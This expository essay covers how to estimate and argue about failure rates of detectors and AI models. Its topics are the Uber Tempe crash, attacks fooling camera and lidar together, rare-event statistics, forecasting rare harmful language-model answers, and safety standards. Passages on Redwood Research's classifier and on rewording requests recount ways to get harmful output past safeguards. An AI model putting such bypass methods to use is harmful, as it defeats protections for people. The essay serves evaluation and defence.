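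The sensors worked, since both radar and lidar detected her more than five seconds before the crash. Perception failed in a narrower sense, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The decisive error was in fusion, when the program combined successive observations, because it could have recognised that she was crossing the road even with the wrong label. That error followed from a design choice. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* found that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A pedestrian away from a crossing was hardly a rare input. When the city later counted people on foot along that stretch for 24 hours, it found 66, although a nearby event had probably raised the number.

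The one-second pause was also deliberate. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. In effect, it had adopted an "alarm only if both" rule, in which the second channel was either the system's second look or the operator. That rule reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the operator was a poor backup. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators, and its lack of measures to keep them from becoming complacent, among the contributing factors. The company had also stopped assigning a second operator to each car.

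The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could have served as a separate channel, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought the systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left the Volvo system on. It also made its program keep an object's history when the label changed, and removed the one-second pause.

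When Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through its new software, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the sensors had provided enough information. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because the engineers knew about this crash when they revised the software. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

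### Attacks on more than one sensor

In 2021, Cao and colleagues showed that sensor fusion is a weaker defense against attackers than many people had hoped. Fooling two sensors had seemed much harder than fooling one, but this line of research used a single physical object designed to fool camera and lidar together, as Khan and Hasan (2026) recount in *Cross-Modal Phantom*. Such an object causes a deliberate common-cause failure. The two sensors' error rates can't be multiplied as if they were independent, because the attacker has chosen the object's shape to affect both.

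Research on such attacks is still limited. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that 41 involved tampering with raw sensor input, while only six involved attacks on the fusion stage. Most used simulators or recorded data rather than physical tests. Some studies demonstrated an attack on one sensor and recommended fusion as the defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack. These counts cover published research and don't measure how common any attack is on real roads.

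Khan and Hasan tried to show that an attacker can defeat sensor fusion by making the data from different sensors show the same fake object. They inserted a fake car or pedestrian 20 to 40 metres ahead in each of 400 KITTI scenes, adding matching evidence to the camera image and the lidar data. The detector reported the fake object in 342 scenes, or 85.5 percent. It detected 88 percent of the fake cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, and 83 percent of the fake pedestrians, with an average confidence of 0.56.

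Khan and Hasan edited the data files and built no hardware, so these figures measure only what the detector would do after an attacker had fooled both sensors. A real attacker would have to fool them from the roadside, at the same place and within the same fraction of a second, while the car was moving.

Khan and Hasan's test also doesn't show that agreement between the sensors fooled the detector. The test used PointPillars, which in its standard form is a lidar detector, with camera information attached to the lidar points. If the detector relied mainly on the shape of the point cloud, false lidar points alone might have produced nearly the same success rate. To find out, Khan and Hasan would need to repeat the test with only the false lidar points, with only the false picture, and with both in different places. If the false lidar points alone succeeded in, say, 84 percent of scenes, that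 would show that the detector barely used its camera, whereas 20 percent would show that coordinated deception had overcome a check between the sensors.

### Defences that work for faults and attacks

Sensor dropout training removes one sensor from some training examples so the network learns to manage without it. Essl and colleagues gave their network each scene with both sensors, with lidar alone and with the camera alone. Compared with BEVFusion, this variant scored 8 points higher on lidar alone and 19 points higher on the camera alone, as the earlier table shows. But the training helped little when sensor data was misleading rather than missing. Averaged over all the MultiCorrupt tests they ran, the variant's detection score on corrupted data was 53.2, compared with 52.7 for BEVFusion.

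This training should protect equally well against a dead camera and a camera disabled by a vandal, if the system recognises the loss. It is unlikely to help when an attacker feeds a sensor false data, because the sensor still seems to be working. It also requires at least one other sensor to keep working, and a snowstorm or a determined vandal could easily disable them all.

Thai and colleagues trained their repair networks on damaged data instead, which is closer to the problem of misleading sensors. Correcting both the camera and lidar data raised the average score of Focals Conv-F on corrupted data from 73.7 to 77.0, with no loss on clean data. But their training program corrupted the two sensors' data independently. In their nuScenes experiments, it corrupted each sensor's data with a probability of 0.3, so both were corrupted in only about 9 percent of examples, and usually in unrelated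 ways. Real snow would usually affect both sensors at once. An engineer could address this by training on matching corruptions, with snow in both the image and the point cloud.

Consistency checks compare the output of different sensors, such as a camera and a lidar, and raise a warning when the outputs conflict. They can catch a misaligned camera, a failing lidar or an attack on only one sensor, without having to identify the cause. To avoid a warning, an attacker has to fool both sensors in a coordinated way, which is much harder. But the checks can't detect an error that the sensors share. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar, both show an empty road and the check raises no warning.

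Disagreement is also common in normal use. If two sensors are each wrong in one reading out of 1,000 and their errors are independent, they will disagree about twice in every 1,000 readings. At ten readings a second, that is once every 50 seconds. A car can't brake that often, so the program has to wait to see whether a disagreement persists or look for further evidence. Waiting helps filter out brief errors, but at Tempe a one-second wait used up most of the time left before the collision.

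Routing by reliability means choosing which sensor data to use based on how reliable it is. Zhao and colleagues' SARFusion has a camera branch, a lidar branch and a fused branch, and it chooses one for each possible object according to the conditions in the scene and the quality of the data nearby. It scored 69.2 in simulated fog, while the best of the other detectors scored 61.4. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the routing, because Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of removing it only on clean data, where the score was 70.8 with routing and 70.7 with a single fused branch.

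Both SARFusion and RAF work best when bad data are easy to recognize. Images from a snow-covered lens look very different from clean ones, so a network can learn to give them less weight. An attacker, however, can produce false data that look clean, and neither method has been shown to withstand that. A router might even make the attack easier. If the attacker dazzles the camera, the router will rely on the lidar, leaving only the lidar to deceive. Testing for this would mean obscuring one sensor while giving the other a clear but false view, which none of these studies tried.

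## How to estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe

The simplest way to check a prediction that a pair of sensors will miss one object in a million is to run the system on inputs like those it will receive in use and count the failures. If the system is good, the count will usually be zero, which is consistent with any failure rate from zero up to some limit. This limit is easy to calculate, but halving it takes twice as many tests. For very rare failures, engineers need methods that provide more information per test.

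### What a clean record shows

Suppose a detector fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If each of n independent trials has a small probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is 5 percent when pn is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996). If the true rate were above about 3/n, the chance of no failures would be less than 5 percent. This gives the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

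Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. A major change to the software would restart the count, unless the engineers could show that the earlier miles still applied.

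The failure rate here is the average-case error, so it depends on the mix of inputs. The same detector can have different failure rates in Arizona and Norway, so observing no failures in Arizona does not put an upper bound on the rate in Norway.

Testers can also count too many trials by treating similar images as independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) discusses a warning system for taxiing aircraft that looks for no-entry signs in runs of 12 camera images. Its learned component is allowed to fail on at most two flights in 10,000, so by the rule of three, testers would need 15,000 flights without a failure to show that it meets this limit. If they counted 15,000 images instead, they would cover only 1,250 approaches to a sign. Successive images of one sign are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the sign in one will probably miss it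 in the next.

A single rate can also hide a dangerous condition. If a detector runs for 30,000 hours without failing, the rule of three limits its overall rate to one failure in 10,000 hours. But if only 30 of those hours were in heavy snow, its rate in snow could be as high as one failure in 10 hours. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides a system's operating conditions into situations, such as a windy night with rain, estimates the failure rate in each, and combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs. This shows where data is scarce, but twenty yes-or-no conditions would produce about a million situations, and most of them would have no data.

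### Situations nobody has seen yet

Test logs also contain information about situations that are missing from them. Suppose a fleet drives for 10,000 hours, engineers assign the main event of each hour to a type, and 60 types appear exactly once. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next hour brings a new type at about

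60 / 10,000 = 0.6 percent.

We can see why by removing one hour from the log and treating it as the next hour. Its event would be new only if no other hour contained the same type of event, which is true of 60 of the 10,000 hours.

The 0.6 percent is the chance of meeting a new type of event, which the system may still handle correctly. If the system handled all 60 of the one-off events correctly, and they are typical of the types still to come, the rule of three limits its failure rate on new types to 3/60, or 5 percent. Multiplying this by 0.6 percent gives a limit of three failures in 10,000 hours, the same limit the rule of three gives for the whole test. New types alone could therefore account for all the risk that the test did not rule out.

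The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide events into types. If they count a ladder, a mattress and a sofa on the road as three types instead of one type, debris, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate also applies only to the near future. Over another 10,000 hours the fleet should encounter at most about 60 new types, but the engineers can't tell from the log whether any of them will be disastrous.

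### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling tests suspicious conditions far more often than they occur, then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is how often an input x occurs in use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, each result gets the weight w = p(x)/q(x). With c equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success,

estimated failure rate = (1/n)·Σ w·c, summed over the n tests.

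Suppose a detector fails only in scenes that combine fog with a low sun. Such scenes make up one in 100,000, and the detector fails in a tenth of them, so its failure rate is one in a million. Testing on randomly chosen scenes would take about a million scenes to find one failure. Engineers with a simulator can instead generate 1,000 scenes and make half of them foggy with a low sun. The detector fails in about 50. These scenes are 50,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so each failure is counted as 1/50,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 × (1/50,000) / 1,000, or one in a million, using a thousandth as many scenes.

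The method is right on average whatever conditions the engineers choose, but a single run can be badly wrong if they overlook a cause of failure. Suppose the detector also fails in one ordinary scene in 10,000. There is a 95 percent chance that the 500 ordinary scenes in the test contain no such failure. The estimate then stays at one in a million, which is about 100 times too low, and nothing in the results would reveal the error. If one such failure does turn up, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to one in 500, which is far too high.

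Multilevel splitting reaches failures through a series of near misses, so engineers don't have to guess where the failures are. To identify near misses, it needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure. For a classifier, this can be the highest score given to any wrong answer minus the score given to the right one. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

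In a small example, a program draws 1,000 random scenes and keeps the 100 closest to failure. It replaces the other 900 with copies of those 100, then changes every scene in ten small random steps. It rejects any step that takes a scene further from failure than the worst of the 100, and an additional rule for accepting steps keeps common kinds of scene common. The program now has 1,000 varied scenes that are all as close to failure as the top tenth of the original ones. It again keeps the closest 100, and repeats the process. If 300 of the 1,000 scenes cause a failure after five rounds, the estimated failure rate is

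0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 in a million.

This takes 51,000 runs of the detector, including the small steps. The same number of plain tests would have an 86 percent chance of finding no failures.

Webb and colleagues checked splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A mathematical proof method had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety requirements and could not violate the other 328. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the others, taking about three seconds per requirement. Plain testing with ten billion samples took about three minutes per requirement and missed eight of the rarest violations. The two methods gave matching rates for more common violations. They also agreed on an image classifier with about two million parameters, at noise levels where plain testing could still find errors.

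They then used the method to track a digit classifier's error rate during training to protect it against changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors from random changes of up to 0.2 kept falling as training went on, but errors from changes of up to 0.3 began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. Training longer against small changes therefore made the network worse at handling large ones.

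Splitting works well if near misses lead to failures. If a detector is confidently right about every scene except for an isolated pocket of errors, the program has no near misses to follow and could easily stop with an estimate of zero.

### Learning from weaker versions

For some systems, a test shows only whether they failed and gives no useful score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, handled this by learning from earlier versions of the same system. They trained one set of programs to drive a simulated racing car and another to keep a simulated human body standing. The programs failed often enough early in training to teach a separate network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous.

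To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions at random and tests only the one with the highest predicted risk. This is an adversarial search limited to conditions that could arise naturally. To estimate a failure rate, the method uses importance sampling and tests each condition in proportion to the square root of its predicted risk, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right. A condition that is 100 times as risky as another and just as common gets ten times as many tests.

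| | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: tests to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: time to find a failure | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Driving: tests to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing: tests to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Standing: time to find a failure | 77 hours | 6 minutes |
| Standing: tests to estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The search figures are for the median of five trained programs. In the rows on estimating the rate, the method had to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. The guided times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for standing. With training included, the guided search still found a failure 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for standing.

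The standing program had trained on 300,000 attempts and fell about once in 110,000. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall, more than the program trained on. In another test, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the program. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing picked a version that was more than three times as reliable.

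They also tried replaying the conditions that had caused falls during training. This was usually faster than random testing, but it found no falls for one of the five standing programs, because that program had learned to handle those conditions and still fell in others. Testing a detector on a fixed collection of past failures can have the same weakness. The guided search has a related problem. It relies on the finished system failing in the same sorts of conditions as its earlier versions, so it would probably miss a kind of failure that only appeared late in training.

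### Rare outputs of language models

Much of the recent work on rare failures concerns language models, which answer billions of queries a day. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known rates. They fed random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) to three small models and looked at how often a particular token was the model's top choice for the next token. By running each model 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of string, they found tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually miss an output this rare.

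Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for strings that made the token more likely. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split each of the model's internal states into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counted how many would produce the token, without having to search for strings that made it more likely. This works if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and QLD was also more accurate than plain sampling.

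Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods like QLD because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when an input that produces it is hard to find. Their example is a program that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is practically impossible, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of that code's probability.

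Many of their estimates came out as zero, which their accuracy measure couldn't handle, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Their ranking of the methods depended on this adjustment, which nobody could make in practice because the true rates would be unknown. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test on the same models without the adjustment and added a form of multilevel splitting that makes its small steps in the model's internal state, because text can't change gradually.

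Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting came closest to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low. Parulekar and Liu say these were too low because the bell-shaped distribution they had fitted to the internal states didn't match the real extremes.

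Which method is best therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did best. For a detector whose failures could kill people, an estimate that is ten times too high is usually safer than an estimate of zero, so QLD's bias may be an advantage.

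### Forecasting from the worst cases

Extreme-value methods use the worst results in a small test to forecast the worst result in a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to requests for dangerous information. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request it nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers measured this chance, p, for each request in a test set, took the ten highest values and fitted a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of requests.

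If the line holds, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third at each further step, the worst request in 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A model that never gave a harmful answer in a small test could therefore readily give one to somebody once it has many users.

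Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, with requests about 19 dangerous substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

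Over all sample sizes, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual request can tilt it.

Estimating the chance that a model gives any harmful answer, rather than one particular sentence, can require sampling a very large number of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced this number with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more readily, then weighted each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many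 answers. However, this check used 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which plain sampling had found nothing harmful, so it provides little evidence of accuracy for rates much below one in 10,000, although some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

Their results also show that one harmless answer to a request is little evidence that a model won't give a harmful one on another try. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

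Harmless rewording of a request could greatly change the estimates. Another language model wrote 25 rewordings of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, without trying to get round the refusals. The worst of them raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19 percent. An attacker could try many more rewordings and use the most effective one.

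Angell and colleagues then split their 7,725 reworded requests at random and found that extreme-value forecasts based on 30 percent of them predicted the worst cases in the rest well. This test was easier than a real forecast would be, because each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the remaining 70 percent had other versions of itself in the sample used to make the forecast.

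### Whether fixing failures makes them rarer

A search that finds failures quickly also supplies examples to train on, but training on them may not lower the failure rate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model continued a story by a sentence, and a classifier was meant to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The team treated every injury that got through as a catastrophe.

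The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it failed to detect, and a language model paraphrased these to produce more. In a final round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of the chance of injury. After each round, the team added the new examples, removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts, and retrained the classifier, so that any improvement would come from the kind of examples and not their number. They also set the classifier to block anything it rated as having more than about a 0.2 percent chance of injury.

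| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless excerpts blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The training doubled the work needed to find a failure but made no measurable difference to the rate of natural failures. The second result is weak evidence that the training had no effect on that rate, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with any rate from about one in 10,000 to three in 1,000. If the training had halved the rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, and the test could easily have shown no change.

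The team later said that its first announcement of the project had been too positive. The team had hoped that nobody would be able to find an injury the classifier had missed, but random sampling still found some. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the continuation a 0.1 percent chance of containing an injury and let it through.

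The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' examples rather than the injuries in them. This would explain why new examples of this kind became harder to find while the rate of natural failures stayed the same. Most of the contractors' examples were also borderline, such as an indirect mention of an injury the day before, because their instructions rewarded a low score rather than a serious injury. The researchers thought that more frequent retraining and examples with worse injuries might have helped, so they did not take the project as proof that the approach fails.

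### When someone chooses the trials

None of these rates limits what an attacker can do, because each describes inputs drawn from some fixed distribution. The rule of three assumes independent draws, but an attacker uses the result of one attempt to choose the next. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for requests that one program generated in advance and did not study people who adapt their requests to the model's answers.

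A natural failure rate does limit an attacker who can only make existing situations more common. If the attacker can make no input more than k times as common as it is naturally, then

failure rate under attack ≤ k × natural failure rate.

An intruder who can choose the night, but nothing else, might wait for the worst night in 1,000. This makes k equal to 1,000, so a natural failure rate of one in a million could rise to one in 1,000 at most. An attacker who can compose the input might use an altered photograph that has practically no chance of occurring naturally. In that case k is so large that the formula gives no useful upper limit. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own method, which ignores any set of failures whose total probability is below a chosen threshold. They suggest that when there is a capable adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter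 more than how common failures are.

Repetition increases the difference, as with the stadium scanner that passed the same badly coded bag on every visit. A trained model that has stopped learning has the same weakness because, as Pai points out, it always gives the same answer to the same input.

Ziegler and colleagues measured the time needed to find a failure, which is closer to what a defender needs to know. That time depends on who is searching and which tool they use, and someone with a better tool could be much faster. It also covers only the first failure. An attacker who takes 26 minutes to find a sentence that gets past the classifier can reuse it until somebody retrains the classifier.

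## What a safety case must argue about each source

Anyone deciding whether to switch on a detector needs to know how often it fails by chance, how hard it is to fool, and why they should believe both answers. Engineers set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases come from fields such as nuclear power, rail and aerospace, where engineers mostly worry about accidental failures.

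### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three separate parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most one visible gun in ten in lit corridors". Evidence is a record of facts, such as the results of 300 trials in which actors carried guns past the cameras. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Here it would have to show that the actors carried the guns the way people do outside a trial, and that the test corridors resemble the other lit corridors.

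The argument is the easiest part to neglect, because the evidence can be accurate and still have little to do with the claim. Assurance 2.0, a method meant to prevent this, requires the writers of a safety case to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*). In the gun trials, one defeater would be that the actors knew they were in a test and held their guns where the cameras could see them. The writers must either refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This works against the tendency of people who want to sell or buy a detector to collect only favourable results, though it can't help with a defeater that nobody thinks of.

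### A rate and an effort

A claim about accidents has the form "in this operating environment, the detector's failure rate is at most X". Both the environment and the limit need to be defined carefully.

Car engineers call the stated environment the operational design domain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines one for a self-parking car, using quantities the car can measure. For example, it grades fog by visibility, and the worst grade is anything below 60 metres. A measured visibility of 50 metres then settles whether the claim still applies, even if people disagree about whether the evening is foggy.

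The limit should depend on how much harm a failure would do. In Pai's aircraft example, losing the warning about no-entry signs counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows about once in 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of how component failures combine gives an allowance of four missed signs in 10,000 flights, which Pai halves because a flight passes two such signs on average. Carmakers also use general principles, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several. One is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and another is to do at least as well as whatever the new system replaces.

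For attacks, the safety case must argue that an attacker with specified knowledge, access and equipment will not cause the error within a specified amount of effort. The usual evidence is that skilled people tried and failed. Suppose ten teams each spend 40 hours on an attack and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 26 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of all ten failing, so up to about a quarter of similar teams might succeed. The test also doesn't show whether a team with 400 hours or a stolen copy of the software would succeed.

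| | Failure-rate claim | Resistance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Operating records, random trials, weighted simulation | Attacks by skilled testers, mathematical guarantees for small changes |
| What defeats it | More failures than the limit allows, or trials unlike real use | One repeatable attack within the stated effort |
| What makes it expire | New software, sensors, surroundings or habits | New software, a published attack, better tools, leaked model files |

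Rate claims and resistance claims can expire at very different speeds. A single failure seldom refutes a rate claim, and a well-run site that tracks its failures can see the claim weaken over months. A resistance claim can become false within hours, after somebody posts a video showing an attack. Both kinds of claim expire when the software changes, and Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. A school district's contract should therefore require either a fixed version or notice and new tests before each update.

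### Where the standards put deception

Car safety standards sort failures by cause in unusual detail. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken cable or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the design can't handle a situation or the driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way. The boundary is not always obvious. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the Soviet missile alarm of 1983 to a malfunction, but if sunlight on clouds caused it, a carmaker would probably treat the same sort of error under ISO 21448.

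ISO 21448 divides situations into four areas, according to whether the engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes how the work differs between the two unsafe areas. For known unsafe situations, engineers find the exact conditions under which the system fails and then show that they have dealt with those conditions. For unknown unsafe situations, they search with simulations and randomised trials, and try to show that the remaining risk is acceptably small. The two safe areas should grow as this work goes on.

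"Unknown" in this scheme means unknown to the engineers. Teenagers may know how to produce a situation that the manufacturer has never seen. The remaining risk may also be acceptable only because unknown situations are rare, but an attacker can make one common. ISO 21448 avoids these problems by excluding cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a feature from its scope.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components in cars, including tests of how well a model handles rare situations. Hodge and colleagues say it specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify it. It extends the two standards on accidents, so it probably does not cover attackers fully.

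AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies to autonomous systems more widely. It has six stages, each of which produces part of a safety case: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Chen and colleagues note that the required evidence is hard to produce and that AMLAS concentrates on the period before release. No stage is specifically about attackers, though a developer could write a safety requirement that covers them.

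ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, covers attackers. Its users list what an attacker could damage and how, then rate how feasible each attack is. One of its rating methods considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity an attack needs, and a resistance claim has to state much the same things. But the standard grew out of protecting electronic systems from intrusion, which some deceptions don't require. If somebody hangs a picture of an empty road across a lane, the security team may leave the case to the safety team because nobody has touched the car, and the safety team may leave it out because it is deliberate. A careful security team would include it as an attack on the camera's data.

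Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar division for high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit the system's vulnerabilities, including through "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones.

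| Event | Car standard | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A camera cable works loose | ISO 26262 | Paragraph 4 |
| Low sun hides a pedestrian | ISO 21448 | Paragraph 4 |
| A hacker alters the detector's software | ISO/SAE 21434 | Paragraph 5 |
| Somebody hangs a picture of a road across a lane | ISO/SAE 21434, if the analysts think of it | Probably paragraph 5 |

Some deceptions fit the Act's wording badly. A student who hides a gun under a coat is deceiving the detector, but it is hard to describe that as exploiting a vulnerability. A member of staff who misuses a login to send a false alert may not count as an unauthorised third party. A court could bring either case under paragraph 4, which mentions errors that arise from interaction with people, but a developer who reads the two paragraphs as separate checklists could easily miss both.

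These obligations are not yet binding. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them without changing the obligations. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

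Under the amending law's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration shows the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the rule should reduce paperwork without lowering the standard. However, an assessor used to checking passwords and updates may still pass a detector that nobody has tried to fool with a physical object.

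A gun detector in a European school might not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list of stand-alone uses as exhaustive. The list includes dispatching emergency services, which could cover software that calls the police by itself. It also includes detecting forbidden behaviour by students, but only during tests. Software that only alerts school staff may fall outside both. Adding a human check would not take a system off the list, because the Commission classifies systems by their purpose.

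### A worked case: the school gun detector

Every number in this example is invented. A district has 20 schools that open 200 days a year, or 4,000 school-days. Its detector covers lit corridors and entrances. When the software flags an object, a reviewer at a monitoring company looks at the image. If the reviewer agrees, a trained staff member also looks and calls the police. The district wants to limit two harms: armed police confronting a harmless student (a wrongful call), and a gun that the system fails to report.

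To estimate how often natural false alarms would lead to wrongful police calls, the company ran the whole process in 60 similar schools for a year without calling anyone. In 12,000 school-days the software flagged 24,000 objects, and none would have led to a police call. By the rule of three, the rate of wrongful calls is below one in 4,000 school-days, so the district can expect at most one a year. The main defeater is that the school-days are not independent. If a realistic toy gun becomes popular next spring, it will turn up in all 20 schools at once. The reviewers also knew that no real call depended on them, which may have made them calmer or more careless.

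The district has to measure the rate of natural misses in staged trials, because hardly anyone carries a gun openly through a school. When actors carried guns on 300 walks, the software missed 24 guns, or 8 percent, though with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 12 percent. Reviewers rejected another 2 percent of guns in test images, so the software and reviewers together miss about 10 percent. If somebody openly carries a gun once in five years, the district should expect 0.02 such misses a year.

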